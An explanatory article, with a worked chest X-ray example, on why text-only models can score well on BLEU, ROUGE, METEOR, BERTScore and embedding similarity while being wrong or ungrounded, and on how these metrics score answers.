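# Why a text-only model can score well on text similarity metrics while being weak on factual grounding

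## Generated answers, reference answers and grounding

Question answering is a standard way to test language models. In generative question answering, the model writes an answer in its own words, whereas older systems copied one from a document. *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) defines the task as generating new text in answer to a question. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions. Each question comes with a reference answer, usually written by a person, that the benchmark treats as correct. The model's answer, which is to be scored, is called the candidate answer.

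Grading every candidate answer by hand is slow and expensive, so a program usually does it, often by computing a similarity metric, a score for how closely the candidate answer resembles the reference answer. Answers that closely resemble the reference are often right, but not always. Many questions depend on an image, a video or a medical scan, and a model that never receives the scan can write a sentence very similar to the reference answer and still be wrong about the patient.

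### Why free-form answers are hard to grade

Grading a multiple-choice question takes little more than checking whether two letters match. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, describe grading as deciding whether a response belongs to the set of correct answers. Multiple choice reduces that set to a single option, while an open question in ordinary language usually has too many valid phrasings to list.

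A grader that accepts only exact copies of the reference answer "Lionel Messi" rejects "Messi", "Leo Messi" and "Lionel Andrés Messi", although all three name the same footballer. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) compared exact matching with human judgement on Natural Questions, a set of queries that people typed into Google. Exact matching marked 56.1% of one system's answers correct, while people who read the same answers marked 68.4% correct. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) found a similar problem with newer models, where exact matching rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Accepting any answer that contained the reference answer reduced the false rejections to 19 but let in two wrong answers, and any looser rule risks the same kind of error.

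Switching to multiple choice creates another problem, because the options contain clues to the answer. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right option from the options alone. On MMMU-Pro, a ten-option benchmark of exam questions with images, it succeeded 51% of the time without seeing the image or the question. *DatBench* (DatologyAI Team, 2026) removed the options from AI2D, a benchmark about school science diagrams, and had vision-language models (models that take images as well as text) write their answers instead. Average accuracy fell from 77.56% to 40.53%, partly because the models could no longer pick the right option by luck.

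Similarity metrics fall between exact matching and a human reader because they give partial credit. BLEU and ROUGE, which came from machine translation and summarisation, count the words and runs of words that two texts share. BERTScore and sentence-embedding similarity compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to words or sentences so that similar uses get similar lists. *EmbGen* (2026) follows typical current practice, using BLEU, ROUGE and a related score, METEOR, as a "coarse measure" of overlap and an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, to assess correctness.

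Other researchers label an answer correct when its similarity score passes a cut-off. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) lists the cut-offs in use. Some studies require a score above 0.3 on ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE. Others use 0.5, or require an embedding similarity above 0.9, so the same answer can count as correct in one study and wrong in another.

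### Agreement with the reference, and truth

An answer is factually correct if what it says is true, but a reference answer is only someone's record of the truth and may be wrong or incomplete. Wang and colleagues found factual errors in some of their reference answers but still marked candidates against them. Feng and colleagues later relabelled 400 answers from that collection, using annotators who looked up the facts and never saw the references. They estimated that about 30% of the answers originally marked wrong were correct, while only about 4% of those marked right were wrong. So a match with the reference is fairly good evidence that an answer is true, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is false.

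One reason is that candidate answers often include information that the reference does not. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) gives the example of a question about where the band One Direction is from, with the reference answer "London, England". GPT-3.5 answered London, England, and added Mullingar, which is true but appears in neither the reference answer nor the passages given to the model.

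Valjakka and colleagues separate two tests that graders tend to confuse here, reference faithfulness and factual correctness. An answer fails reference faithfulness if it makes any claim that the reference does not support. It fails factual correctness only if it contradicts the reference or makes a specific false claim. A wrong core answer fails both tests, as does a correct one with a false detail added. The Mullingar answer fails only reference faithfulness.

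### Correctness and grounding

An answer is grounded when the evidence supports its statements and the statements depend on the evidence. The evidence is the image, video, 3D scene, measurement or document that determines which answer is right.

Many papers check only whether the evidence supports the answer, often calling this faithfulness. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that this is not enough. They study systems that retrieve and cite documents, and they require that the cited document also play a causal part in producing the statement. For example, a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can write "Berlin" and then cite a retrieved document that happens to agree. Its output is identical to that of a model that used the document. In their experiments, up to 57% of citations were added after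 the fact in this way. A reader can check support by comparing the answer with the evidence, but checking whether the answer depends on the evidence requires changing the evidence and seeing whether the answer changes.

An answer can be correct without being grounded in the input, or grounded in it but false. *DatBench* contains the question "What color is the toilet?" A model that had no picture reasoned that most toilets are white and answered "white". This guess was correct but ungrounded, because the model would have given the same answer about a pink toilet. If a model reads a museum leaflet that misprints the year the museum opened and repeats that year, its answer is grounded but false.

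Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, labelled sentences for faithfulness and correctness and found all four combinations, including sentences that were faithful but incorrect because the source was outdated or inaccurate. One of their examples is harder to classify. A model is asked when the novel *1984* was written, and the document gives only its year of publication, 1949. The model answers that George Orwell wrote it in 1949, but he wrote it in 1948. The answer looks well supported because it stays so close to the document, even though the document does not give the year he wrote the novel.

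Answers that are grounded but wrong are not rare. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) compares memory systems for AI agents on questions about long conversations, and counts an answer as fully grounded only if the source supports every checkable claim in it. For one system, SimpleMem, 82.3% of answers were fully grounded and 73.6% were both grounded and correct, so nearly 9% were fully grounded but wrong. Some grounded errors are failures to answer. *Orbit AI* (2026), on question answering for businesses, notes that a response can be faithful but incorrect if it says evidence is missing for a question that has an answer.

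Conversely, a model can answer correctly while relying little on the evidence. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer et al., 2026) tested eight systems on yes-or-no questions about X-rays, then repeated each question with another patient's X-ray for which the correct answer was the opposite. The four systems that made real use of the image changed between 48% and 60% of their correct answers. The answers they kept were wrong for the new X-ray. A fifth system, the medical model LLaVA-Med-7B, answered yes regardless of the image, so it was correct whenever the finding was present.

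Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Composition, Not Conversation*, tested more directly whether models could identify the evidence for their answers. They split 93 scenes into layers, most with one object each, and required models to name the layers that supported their answers. As questions needed more layers, the models' ability to name the right ones fell much faster than the accuracy of their answers. The researchers caution that the layers a model names may not be the ones it used.

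### Text-only models

A text-only model, also called a blind or no-image model, receives the words of the question but none of the non-text evidence. It can be either a language model that doesn't accept images, like the two Lotfinia and colleagues included, or a vision-language model tested without the image. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark for vision-language models, uses the second method and keeps the prompt and scoring rules unchanged.

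The two methods can give different results on the same benchmark. When Lotfinia and colleagues withheld the X-ray, the vision-language model Gemma-4-26B declined to answer every question about whether a finding was present. Qwen3-VL-32B still answered, and was right on 64% of the questions it had answered correctly with the X-ray. A refusal shows that the model detected that the image was missing, but it doesn't show how many questions a model that guessed could answer correctly from the wording alone.

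A text-only model mainly serves as a baseline for judging higher scores. Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, argued that the usual baselines, random guessing or always giving the most common answer, are too easy to beat, because a trained model picks up patterns in the wording of questions. In one of their tests, an agent answered questions about simulated houses. Always giving the most common answer scored 19.8%, a model with only the question scored 48.8%, and the full model with vision scored 64.0%. The full model's lead is therefore 44 points over the most common answer but only 15 over the text-only model. *SAW-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of awareness of one's surroundings, includes a "Blind LLM" for the same reason, to measure how much the visual input contributes. A high text-only score is therefore first of all a sign of a possible problem with the questions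 or with how the answers are scored.

Text-only models can ground their answers when the text contains all the evidence they need. One question in *DatBench*, from a set of mathematics problems with images, is how many times Mary writes the digit 2 if she writes all the numbers from 1 to 30. A model without the image worked through the units and the tens and got 13, which was both right and grounded in the text. The same applies to any task where the evidence is text and the model receives it, like the passages in the One Direction example.

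Another *DatBench* question, how many stages a mosquito goes through in its development, is harder to classify. The answer, four, is common knowledge, so a model that gives it without the diagram is right for a good reason, but the question was meant to test whether the model could read the diagram.

A text-only model can only guess when neither the prompt's wording nor general knowledge settles the answer. Lotfinia and colleagues gave their text-only controls the same prompt about a finding whether or not the patient had it, so the models could not tell the two groups apart. The better control scored 49.4% on a measure that weights the two groups equally, where a constant answer scores 50%.

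### A chest X-ray

Take the question "What does this chest X-ray show?" The evidence is the X-ray, and the reference answer is "There is a small pleural effusion on the left side." A pleural effusion is fluid that has collected around the lung. Two candidate answers come back:

- **Candidate A:** "There is a small pleural effusion on the right side."
- **Candidate B:** "A little fluid has collected around the left lung."

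Candidate A is wrong because it names the wrong side of the chest, although every other word matches the reference answer. Candidate B is correct, but it gives the finding in everyday language and shares few words with the reference. "Left" and "right" are fact-bearing words here, meaning the few words in an answer, such as a name, a number, a side or a negation, that determine whether it is true.

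We cannot tell from either sentence whether it is grounded. A vision-language model could have written A after examining the X-ray and confusing left and right, which is easy to do because a chest X-ray normally shows the patient's left side on the right of the image. A text-only model could have written B, but only by a lucky guess, because the question is worded the same for every patient.

A person who can see the reference answer would mark B right and A wrong. The similarity metrics favour A.

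## How BLEU and ROUGE score an answer

BLEU and ROUGE count the n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, that a candidate answer shares with a reference answer. "On the left side" contains four 1-grams (its single words), three 2-grams ("on the", "the left" and "left side"), two 3-grams and one 4-gram. BLEU divides the number of shared n-grams by the number in the candidate, which gives precision, the share of the candidate that matches the reference. ROUGE originally divided by the number in the reference, which gives recall, the share of the reference that the candidate covers. Papers on question answering now often use a ROUGE score that combines precision and recall.

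### BLEU

Papineni, Roukos, Ward and Zhu introduced BLEU in 2002 as a fast, cheap substitute for the people who judged machine translations. It starts from four precisions, one for each n from 1 to 4:

pₙ = matching n-grams ÷ all n-grams in the candidate

Under a clipping rule, an n-gram counts as a match at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. The chest X-ray reference contains "left" once, so the candidate "left left left left" has a 1-gram precision of 1/4, instead of the 4/4 it would have without the rule.

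Precision alone favours very short answers, since the single word "effusion" matches the same reference perfectly. BLEU corrects for this with a brevity penalty (BP), which depends on the length of the candidate, c, and the length of the reference, r:

BP = 1 if c ≥ r, otherwise e^(1 − r/c)

BLEU-4 = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The one-word answer "effusion" has a brevity penalty of e^(−9), which multiplies its score by almost zero. The second factor in BLEU-4 is the geometric mean of the four precisions. The longer n-grams roughly check word order and grammar. Because the mean multiplies the precisions together, a single zero makes the whole score zero.

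In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) showed that the name BLEU covers a family of metrics with different settings. Researchers choose the number of references, the longest n-gram, how to treat zero counts and how to split the text into words. When Post scored the output of one translation system under several common ways of preparing the text, the results differed by as much as 1.8 points out of 100, more than many of the improvements that papers report.

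### ROUGE

Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, adapted n-gram counting to summarisation. A good summary should cover what a human-written summary covers, so the basic version, ROUGE-N, measures recall:

ROUGE-N = matching n-grams ÷ all n-grams in the reference

ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS) instead, the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the reference has m words and the candidate has n, then:

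R = LCS ÷ m and P = LCS ÷ n

F = (1 + β²) × P × R ÷ (R + β² × P)

In one of Lin's examples, the reference is "police killed the gunman" and the two candidates are "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Both candidates share only the word pair "the gunman" with the reference, so their ROUGE-2 scores are equal, although the second reverses who did the killing. ROUGE-L gives the first candidate 0.75 because its longest common subsequence with the reference ("police the gunman") has three of the four words, and gives the second 0.50 because its longest has only two.

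The number β sets how much recall matters. In the summarisation evaluations that Lin used, β was so large that only recall counted. That did little harm because the summaries had a set length, such as 10 or 100 words. Answers to questions can be any length, so under recall alone a model could gain by writing more. Setting β to 1 gives equal weight to precision and recall, and the result, F1, is twice the number of matching words divided by the total number of words in both texts. *Parameter-Efficient Multimodal Instruction Tuning for Romanian Vision–Language Models* (Dima, Smădu and Cercel, 2026) uses the F1 version of ROUGE-L, a summarisation measure from 2004, alongside BERTScore to score answers to questions about photographs.

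### Candidates A and B

The reference answer for the chest X-ray is "There is a small pleural effusion on the left side", which has ten words. Candidate A is wrong because it has "right" instead of "left". Candidate B, which is correct, reads "A little fluid has collected around the left lung" and has nine words. The table ignores capital letters and full stops.

| | Candidate A (wrong) | Candidate B (correct) |
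|---|---|---|
| Matching 1-grams | 9 of 10 | 3 of 9 |
| Matching 2-grams | 7 of 9 | 1 of 8 |
| Matching 3-grams | 6 of 8 | 0 of 7 |
| Matching 4-grams | 5 of 7 | 0 of 6 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 0.89 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.78 | 0 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.90 | 0.32 |

In candidate A, the word "right" does not match the reference, so one unigram, two bigrams, two 3-grams and two 4-grams fail to match. The product of the four precisions is 0.375, and its fourth root, the BLEU score, is 0.78. The longest common subsequence contains every word except "right", so ROUGE-L is 9/10, the same as ROUGE-1.

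Candidate B shares "a", "the" and "left" with the reference, in that order, so ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L each have three matches. F1 for both is 2 × 3 ÷ (10 + 9), or 6/19. Candidate B's only matching 2-gram is "the left". It has no matching 3-gram, so BLEU-4 is zero whatever the other precisions are.

Small choices in preparing the text also change these scores, as Post's results would suggest. If the full stop counts as a word, candidate A's BLEU-4 falls from 0.78 to 0.74. If matching is case-sensitive, the "A" that opens candidate B no longer matches the reference's "a", and B's ROUGE-1 falls from 0.32 to 0.21. Neither choice changes which candidate scores higher.

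### From whole test sets to a single answer

The original evidence that BLEU and ROUGE agree with human ratings concerned averages over many texts. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia et al., 2025) reports that researchers first validated BLEU on Chinese-to-English translation and ROUGE on news summaries, both at the system level. In this kind of validation, researchers give each system one overall score, then check whether the systems that score well are also the ones people rate highly.

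Lin found that ROUGE agreed closely with human scores. On one set of 100-word summaries, from 14 systems with 295 summaries each, the correlation between average ROUGE-L and average human scores was 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement. On summaries of about ten words, the closest in length to a short answer, it was 0.97 with a single reference. So ROUGE can rank systems well even on short texts, provided there are hundreds of them. However, the judges, like ROUGE, compared each candidate with a human-written summary. They scored how much of that summary's content the candidate covered, not whether the candidate was true.

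Agreement with human ratings is much weaker for individual texts. Banerjee and Lavie (2005) tested their own metric, METEOR, on a set of Chinese-to-English translations. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.964 across seven systems but averaged 0.331 for single sentences. Some of that drop comes from noise in the human ratings, but adjusting them for differences between judges raised the sentence-level figure only to 0.365.

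BLEU also has a problem with single texts. In its original form, it adds up the matches and the totals over the whole test set before dividing, so a sentence without a matching 4-gram only lowers the pooled precision a little. If candidates A and B formed a test set of two, the pooled precisions would be 12/19, 8/17, 6/15 and 5/13, and BLEU-4 would be 0.44. Scored separately, candidate B gets 0, and the average of the two scores is 0.39.

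Very short answers make this worse. An exact copy of the reference answer "Lionel Messi" contains no 3-grams or 4-grams, so two of the four precisions are zero divided by zero. A program needs a special rule to give this perfect answer any BLEU-4 score.

BLEU's early test sets often had four reference translations of each sentence, so a candidate could match phrases from any of them. Question-answering benchmarks often supply only one reference answer.

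### Why the wrong answer scores higher

**Every word counts equally.** In the chest X-ray reference, "there", "is", "a", "on" and "the" are half the words, and any answer in the same style will contain them. "Left" is one word in ten, so ROUGE-1 deducts the same amount for naming the wrong side of the chest as for writing "upon" instead of "on". The deduction is even smaller with a longer reference. One wrong word in thirty leaves ROUGE-1 at 0.97.

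How much BLEU-4 deducts for a wrong word depends on the word's position. Suppose the reference were "There is a small left pleural effusion" and the candidate again had "right" for "left". The error is medically identical, but the word is now further from the end of the sentence, so three of the four 4-grams no longer match. BLEU-4 is 0.49, compared with 0.78 before.

BLEU and ROUGE give no credit for synonyms. The reference's "pleural effusion" and candidate B's "fluid has collected around the left lung" share no words. Two of candidate B's three matches, "a" and "the", have nothing to do with the diagnosis.

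**Answer length affects the score.** "Left pleural effusion" is a correct answer in the clipped style of a medical note. All three words occur in the reference, but recall is only 3/10, so ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.46. ROUGE-L is lower, at 0.31, because "left" comes after "pleural effusion" in the reference, so the longest common subsequence is only two words. Even BLEU-1, which matches only single words, is 0.10 after the brevity penalty.

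Longer answers lose points as well. Suppose a model copies the reference exactly and adds "and the heart and the right lung look normal". Recall is still perfect, but the nine extra words lower precision to 10/19. ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.69 and BLEU-4 is 0.48, both lower than candidate A's scores. They would be the same whether the addition was true or false.

A text-only model that has learned the usual length and phrasing of the reference answers can get most of this credit without seeing the X-ray. The one word it has to guess accounts for a tenth of the ROUGE-1 score.

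### Usual remedies

Some of the standard fixes for these problems raise candidate B's score, as they should, but none of them changes candidate A's score much.

A second reference answer gives correct paraphrases another chance to match, which can raise the score substantially. Post scored the same set of English-to-Finnish translations from one system at 22.04 BLEU with one reference and 25.25 with two.

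Suppose a second radiologist wrote "There is a little fluid around the left lung". Lin's rule for several references scores the candidate against each one and keeps the best result. Candidate B now shares seven words with a nine-word reference, so its ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L rise from 0.32 to 0.78. BLEU accepts an n-gram that occurs in any of the references, and candidate B's BLEU-4 rises from 0 to 0.43. Candidate A still nearly copies the first reference, so it stays at 0.90 on ROUGE and 0.78 on BLEU. Under these rules an extra reference cannot lower a wrong answer's score, so it helps only by raising the scores of correct answers that are phrased similarly.

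**Smoothing.** Smoothing replaces the zero counts in BLEU with small positive numbers. Chen and Cherry (2014), in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*, compared seven ways of doing it. Three of them are easy to apply to candidate B:

- Replacing each zero count with 0.1 gives a BLEU-4 of 0.05.
- Replacing the first zero with 1/2 and the next with 1/4, as a widely used scoring program does, gives 0.09.
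- Adding 1 to the matches and to the totals for 2-grams and longer gives 0.17.

So when a paper reports "smoothed BLEU" for single answers without naming the method, the score can differ by a factor of three depending on which method was used. Candidate A has no zeros, so the first two methods leave its score at 0.78, and the third raises it to 0.81.

Chen and Cherry tested the smoothing methods against human judgments of paired translations of the same sentence. For translation into English, unsmoothed BLEU matched the human judge's choice in about 58% of pairs, counting ties as half, and the best smoothing method matched it in about 62%. Chance would give 50%. Smoothing keeps a sentence from scoring zero when it has no matching four-word phrase, but the score is still based on shared phrases.

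Stemming reduces words to a common root, so that "computers" matches "computer". It would let an answer that wrote "lungs" match "lung", but it doesn't help candidate B, which uses different vocabulary. It can also raise the score of a wrong answer. In Lin's example, "the gunman kill police" shares three of four words with "police killed the gunman". After stemming it shares all four, so it gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score even though it reverses the event.

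Lin also tested deleting common function words before counting, which often improved agreement with people on summaries of several documents. In the X-ray example, dropping "there", "is", "a", "on", "the", "has" and "around" leaves five words in each text. Candidate A's ROUGE-1 score falls from 0.90 to 0.80, a slightly heavier penalty for the wrong side. Candidate B's falls from 0.32 to 0.20 because only "left" still matches, so the gap between the two candidates grows slightly.

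**Synonym matching.** Banerjee and Lavie designed METEOR partly to fix BLEU's weaknesses on single sentences. It pairs up words in stages, first identical words, then words with the same stem, then synonyms from WordNet, a large dictionary database that groups words by meaning. From the pairs it computes a precision P and a recall R, and combines them with nine times as much weight on recall:

Fmean = 10 × P × R ÷ (R + 9 × P)

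A penalty then reduces the score when the matching words are scattered. The program groups them into as few unbroken chunks as possible and computes:

Penalty = 0.5 × (chunks ÷ matched words)³

Score = Fmean × (1 − Penalty)

Candidate B has three matches and scores 0.26 when only identical words count. WordNet lists "little" and "small" as synonyms, which adds a fourth match and raises the score to 0.38. "Fluid" and "effusion" are not synonyms in general English, so the most important paraphrase in the answer still does not count as a match. Candidate A scores 0.90 because it has nine matches in two chunks.

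On Banerjee and Lavie's data, each matching stage slightly raised METEOR's correlation with human ratings of single sentences. On Arabic-to-English translation, the correlation was 0.312 with identical words, 0.329 with stems added and 0.347 with synonyms added. The synonym stage is crude because it matches two words if they share any sense, regardless of what they mean in context.

Extra references, stemming and synonym matching all let more words count as matches. Scoring Candidate A's error properly instead requires a heavier deduction for the mismatch on "left". One way to do this is to count only named entities or other key terms, as Entity-BLEU does.

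### Short labels

Oliva and colleagues conclude that word-overlap metrics suit short, fact-based texts. This is reasonable for the shortest answers. If the question is "Which side is the effusion on?" and the reference answer is "left", then "right" scores 0 on ROUGE-1. The answer has no other words to match, so the score depends entirely on the fact. But when labels have a second word that many of them share, a wrong answer can get partial credit for that word.

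*SC-Arena* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which language models read a cell's gene activity as text and name the cell type. In its example of a misleading score, the reference label is "T cell" and the candidate is "CD8 T cell, NK cell, B cell". Two of the candidate's three types, NK cells and B cells, are not T cells. But both words of the reference appear in the candidate in the same order, so ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L recall are 2/2, a perfect score.

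The list's precision is lower. It has seven words, and the reference contains "cell" only once, so clipping allows one match for "cell" and one for "T". The wrong list therefore gets a BLEU-1 of 2/7, about 0.29, and a ROUGE-1 F1 of 4/9, about 0.44. Zhao and colleagues describe the list as able to get a high BLEU or ROUGE score, but by the formulas that is true only for recall. ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.50 for both "B cell", which is wrong, and "T lymphocyte", which is another name for a T cell.

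The same study compared BLEU with an LLM judge that had access to the reference label and the Cell Ontology, a standard catalogue of cell types. The judge's scores tended to be higher when the predicted type was closer to the correct one in the catalogue (rank correlation 0.62), so they are a reasonable but imperfect guide to accuracy. C2S-Pythia-410m, a small model trained specifically to name cell types, had the highest judge score, 47.3 out of 100, and a BLEU-1 of 23.7. The general-purpose model DeepSeek-R1 had a judge score of 40.8 and a BLEU-1 of 41.6. BLEU-1 would therefore rank the less accurate model higher.

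In another *SC-Arena* task, models predicted how a cell's gene activity changes after an intervention such as switching off a gene. All ten general-purpose models had BLEU-1 scores between 86 and 92, but the judge, which used databases of gene functions for this task, scored them between 29 and 38. Their BLEU-2 scores were only 18 to 30, so they were writing many of the expected words but seldom in the expected pairs.

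## How BERTScore and sentence-embedding similarity score an answer

Candidate B scores badly on BLEU and ROUGE partly because "fluid" and "lung" are not in the reference answer. BERTScore and sentence-embedding similarity compare vectors instead of spellings, so a related word can earn partial credit. This raises the scores of correct paraphrases, but also those of wrong answers like candidate A, because "right" is closely related to "left".

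### Contextual embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding, also called a vector, is a list of numbers, usually several hundred. Early systems gave each word one fixed vector. In a contextual embedding, the vector depends on the rest of the sentence, so "left" has one vector in "the left lung" and another in "she left early". BERT, a network Google released in 2018, produces contextual embeddings. It learned them mainly by predicting hidden words from the words around them.

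The usual way to compare two vectors u and v is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

Cosine similarity multiplies two vectors number by number, adds the results, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), that gives (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

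### BERTScore step by step

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, proposed the metric for comparing machine translations and image captions with human-written references. It has four steps:

1. Split the candidate and the reference into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and run each text through the network to get one vector per token.
2. Compute the cosine between every candidate token and every reference token.
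3. Match each token to the most similar token in the other text.
4. Average the similarities of these matches.

The average over the candidate's tokens is precision (P), and the average over the reference's tokens is recall (R). As with ROUGE, F1 combines them as 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R), and Zhang and colleagues recommend it for general use. BERTScore has no equivalent of BLEU's clipping rule, so several candidate words can match the same reference word. The researchers also tried a stricter matching method that spreads the matches across the whole text, but it didn't consistently improve results.

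### The credit that a wrong word earns

Let s be the partial credit that a wrong word receives, meaning its cosine with the most similar word in the other text. Suppose a candidate copies a reference of n words but gets one word wrong, and every other word matches perfectly. Precision, recall and F1 are then all equal:

Score = (n − 1 + s) ÷ n = 1 − (1 − s) ÷ n

Setting s to 0 gives ROUGE-1, which scores candidate A at 0.90. If "left" and "right" had a cosine similarity of 0.80, an illustrative value, candidate A would score 0.98. The same error in a 30-word answer would give a score of 0.993.

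The similarity between "left" and "right" is unlikely to be near zero. BERT learned by predicting missing words, and either word fits in "a small pleural effusion on the ___ side". Words that fit the same gaps, such as Monday and Tuesday, two years, or two drug names, tend to get similar vectors. Even an unrelated wrong word gets some credit, because step 3 picks the best match in the whole reference.

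Candidate B gains much more from partial credit than candidate A. The table shows how each word in candidate B matches the reference, with every word treated as one token. The similarities are invented for illustration.

| Word in candidate B | Best match in the reference | Similarity (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| a | a | 0.90 |
| little | small | 0.85 |
| fluid | effusion | 0.75 |
| has | is | 0.70 |
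| collected | effusion | 0.60 |
| around | on | 0.70 |
| the | the | 0.90 |
| left | left | 0.90 |
| lung | pleural | 0.70 |

The average is 0.78, which is candidate B's precision. If the best matches for the ten reference words average 0.76, F1 is 0.77, more than double the paraphrase's 0.32 on ROUGE-1. That is still about 0.2 below candidate A's F1.

A correct paraphrase beats the wrong near-copy only if its matches average more than 1 − (1 − s) ÷ n, which is 0.98 here. That is hard to achieve because the paraphrase loses a little similarity on every word, while the near-copy loses a little on only one. In a real network, changing "left" to "right" also slightly shifts the vectors of the neighbouring words, so candidate A would score somewhat below 0.98.

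### Settings that change the score

Like BLEU, BERTScore is a family of metrics.

Zhang and colleagues tested twelve networks for BERTScore and recommended RoBERTa-large, a later relative of BERT, for English. Each layer of these networks produces its own vector for every token. The researchers chose the layer whose scores agreed best with human ratings of translations, which was the 9th of 12 in the basic version of BERT and the 17th of 24 in RoBERTa-large. Agreement fell sharply in the last few layers.

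**Rarity weighting.** The plain average counts "the" as heavily as "effusion". An optional weight, called inverse document frequency (idf), gives more influence to words that occur in few of the test set's reference answers:

idf(w) = −log(share of reference answers that contain w)

This weighting helps with rare names, but many words that carry facts are common. If "left" occurred in 250 of 1,000 chest X-ray answers in a test set, "effusion" in 100 and a particular surname in one, their weights would be about 1.4, 2.3 and 6.9. "Left", which decides between candidates A and B, would then count for less than "effusion". Words like "no" and "not" also get low weights in any collection that uses them often.

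**Baseline rescaling.** Raw scores rarely come anywhere near zero. To make them easier to read, Zhang and colleagues made a million pairs of random sentences, averaged the pairs' BERTScores to get a baseline b, and stretched the scale:

Rescaled score = (raw score − b) ÷ (1 − b)

The BERTScore paper reports both raw and rescaled scores for several translation systems, so b can be calculated. One English-to-German system scored 0.867 raw and 0.656 rescaled, so b is about 0.61. A German-to-English system scored 0.943 and 0.664, so b is about 0.83. Two unrelated English sentences therefore have an average raw score of about 0.83. Rescaling never changes which answer scores higher. With b at 0.61, the invented scores of 0.98 and 0.77 for candidates A and B become 0.95 and 0.41.

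A paper that reports "BERTScore" without these settings therefore leaves the number almost impossible to interpret.

### One vector for a whole sentence

Sentence-embedding similarity reduces each text to a single vector and computes the cosine similarity between the two vectors. Reimers and Gurevych (2019) developed the approach in *Sentence-BERT*, largely for speed. BERT can score the similarity of two sentences by processing them together, but finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences that way took about 65 hours. Storing one vector per sentence cut this to about five seconds.

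Sentence-BERT runs a sentence through BERT and averages the token vectors. Averages from plain BERT represented meaning poorly, so the researchers trained the network further on about a million sentence pairs that people had labelled as contradiction, entailment (one sentence follows from the other) or neutral. A small classifier predicted each pair's label from the two sentence vectors and the differences between them.

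Even after training on contradictions, the cosine can remain insensitive to them, because the classifier used in training can detect a contradiction from a few of the several hundred numbers in the vectors, while the cosine uses all of them. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) found evidence of this in newer embedding models. Giving more weight to the numbers that best separated negated sentences from paraphrases made the models significantly better at recognising negation, without retraining. The information was already in the vectors, but it had little influence on the unweighted cosine.

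Averaging also dilutes the effect of a wrong word, much as in BERTScore. If all the word vectors in a sentence have the same length and are at right angles to each other, the cosine between candidate A's vector and the reference's is again (n − 1 + s) ÷ n, or 0.98 with the invented s of 0.80. If the word vectors partly point the same way, with an average cosine of 0.3, the result rises to 0.995. In real networks, one changed word can alter the vectors of all the others, so a good network can give the wrong answer a lower score than the formula predicts.

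Compressing each sentence before the comparison also loses some precision. On a standard similarity benchmark, Reimers and Gurevych found that their network roughly matched a BERT that read both sentences together when both trained only on that benchmark's examples. When both trained on the contradiction and entailment pairs first, BERT's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.88, against 0.85 for their network. On a harder task, judging whether two arguments on an unfamiliar topic make the same claim for the same reason, their network scored 0.51 and BERT 0.57. They attribute the gap to BERT's ability to compare the sentences word by word.

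The similarity these models are supposed to measure can itself be fairly high when important information differs. Cao quotes the scale that annotators used for the Semantic Textual Similarity Benchmark, a widely used set of sentence pairs. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it gives 0.6 to sentences that are roughly equivalent but differ in some important information. An annotator who followed that scale would give candidate A about 0.6, even though its diagnosis is wrong.

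### The case for embedding metrics

Zhang and colleagues' opening example uses the reference sentence "people like foreign cars". BLEU and METEOR score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars" because the first shares more words with the reference. BERTScore can match "imported" to "foreign" and "consumers" to "people".

The advantage held up on a large scale. Zhang and colleagues used thousands of individual translations that people had scored for a 2018 translation competition. They measured how closely each metric's ranking matched the human ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. BERTScore's F1 beat BLEU for all seven languages translated into English, with agreement of 0.550 versus 0.415 for German and 0.292 versus 0.145 for Turkish. This matters for grading answers because the test compared the metrics on single sentences, where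 BLEU is weakest.

Results on image captions were more mixed. For twelve captioning systems, the researchers compared each metric's average with the share of captions that people judged at least as good as a human-written one. BLEU (−0.02) and ROUGE-L (0.09) had almost no correlation with that share. BERTScore's recall correlated at 0.89, or 0.92 with rarity weighting, but its precision correlated at −0.11 and its F1, the version most papers report, at only 0.32. The highest correlation, 0.94, came from a metric that was trained on the same captioning data and took the image as an input.

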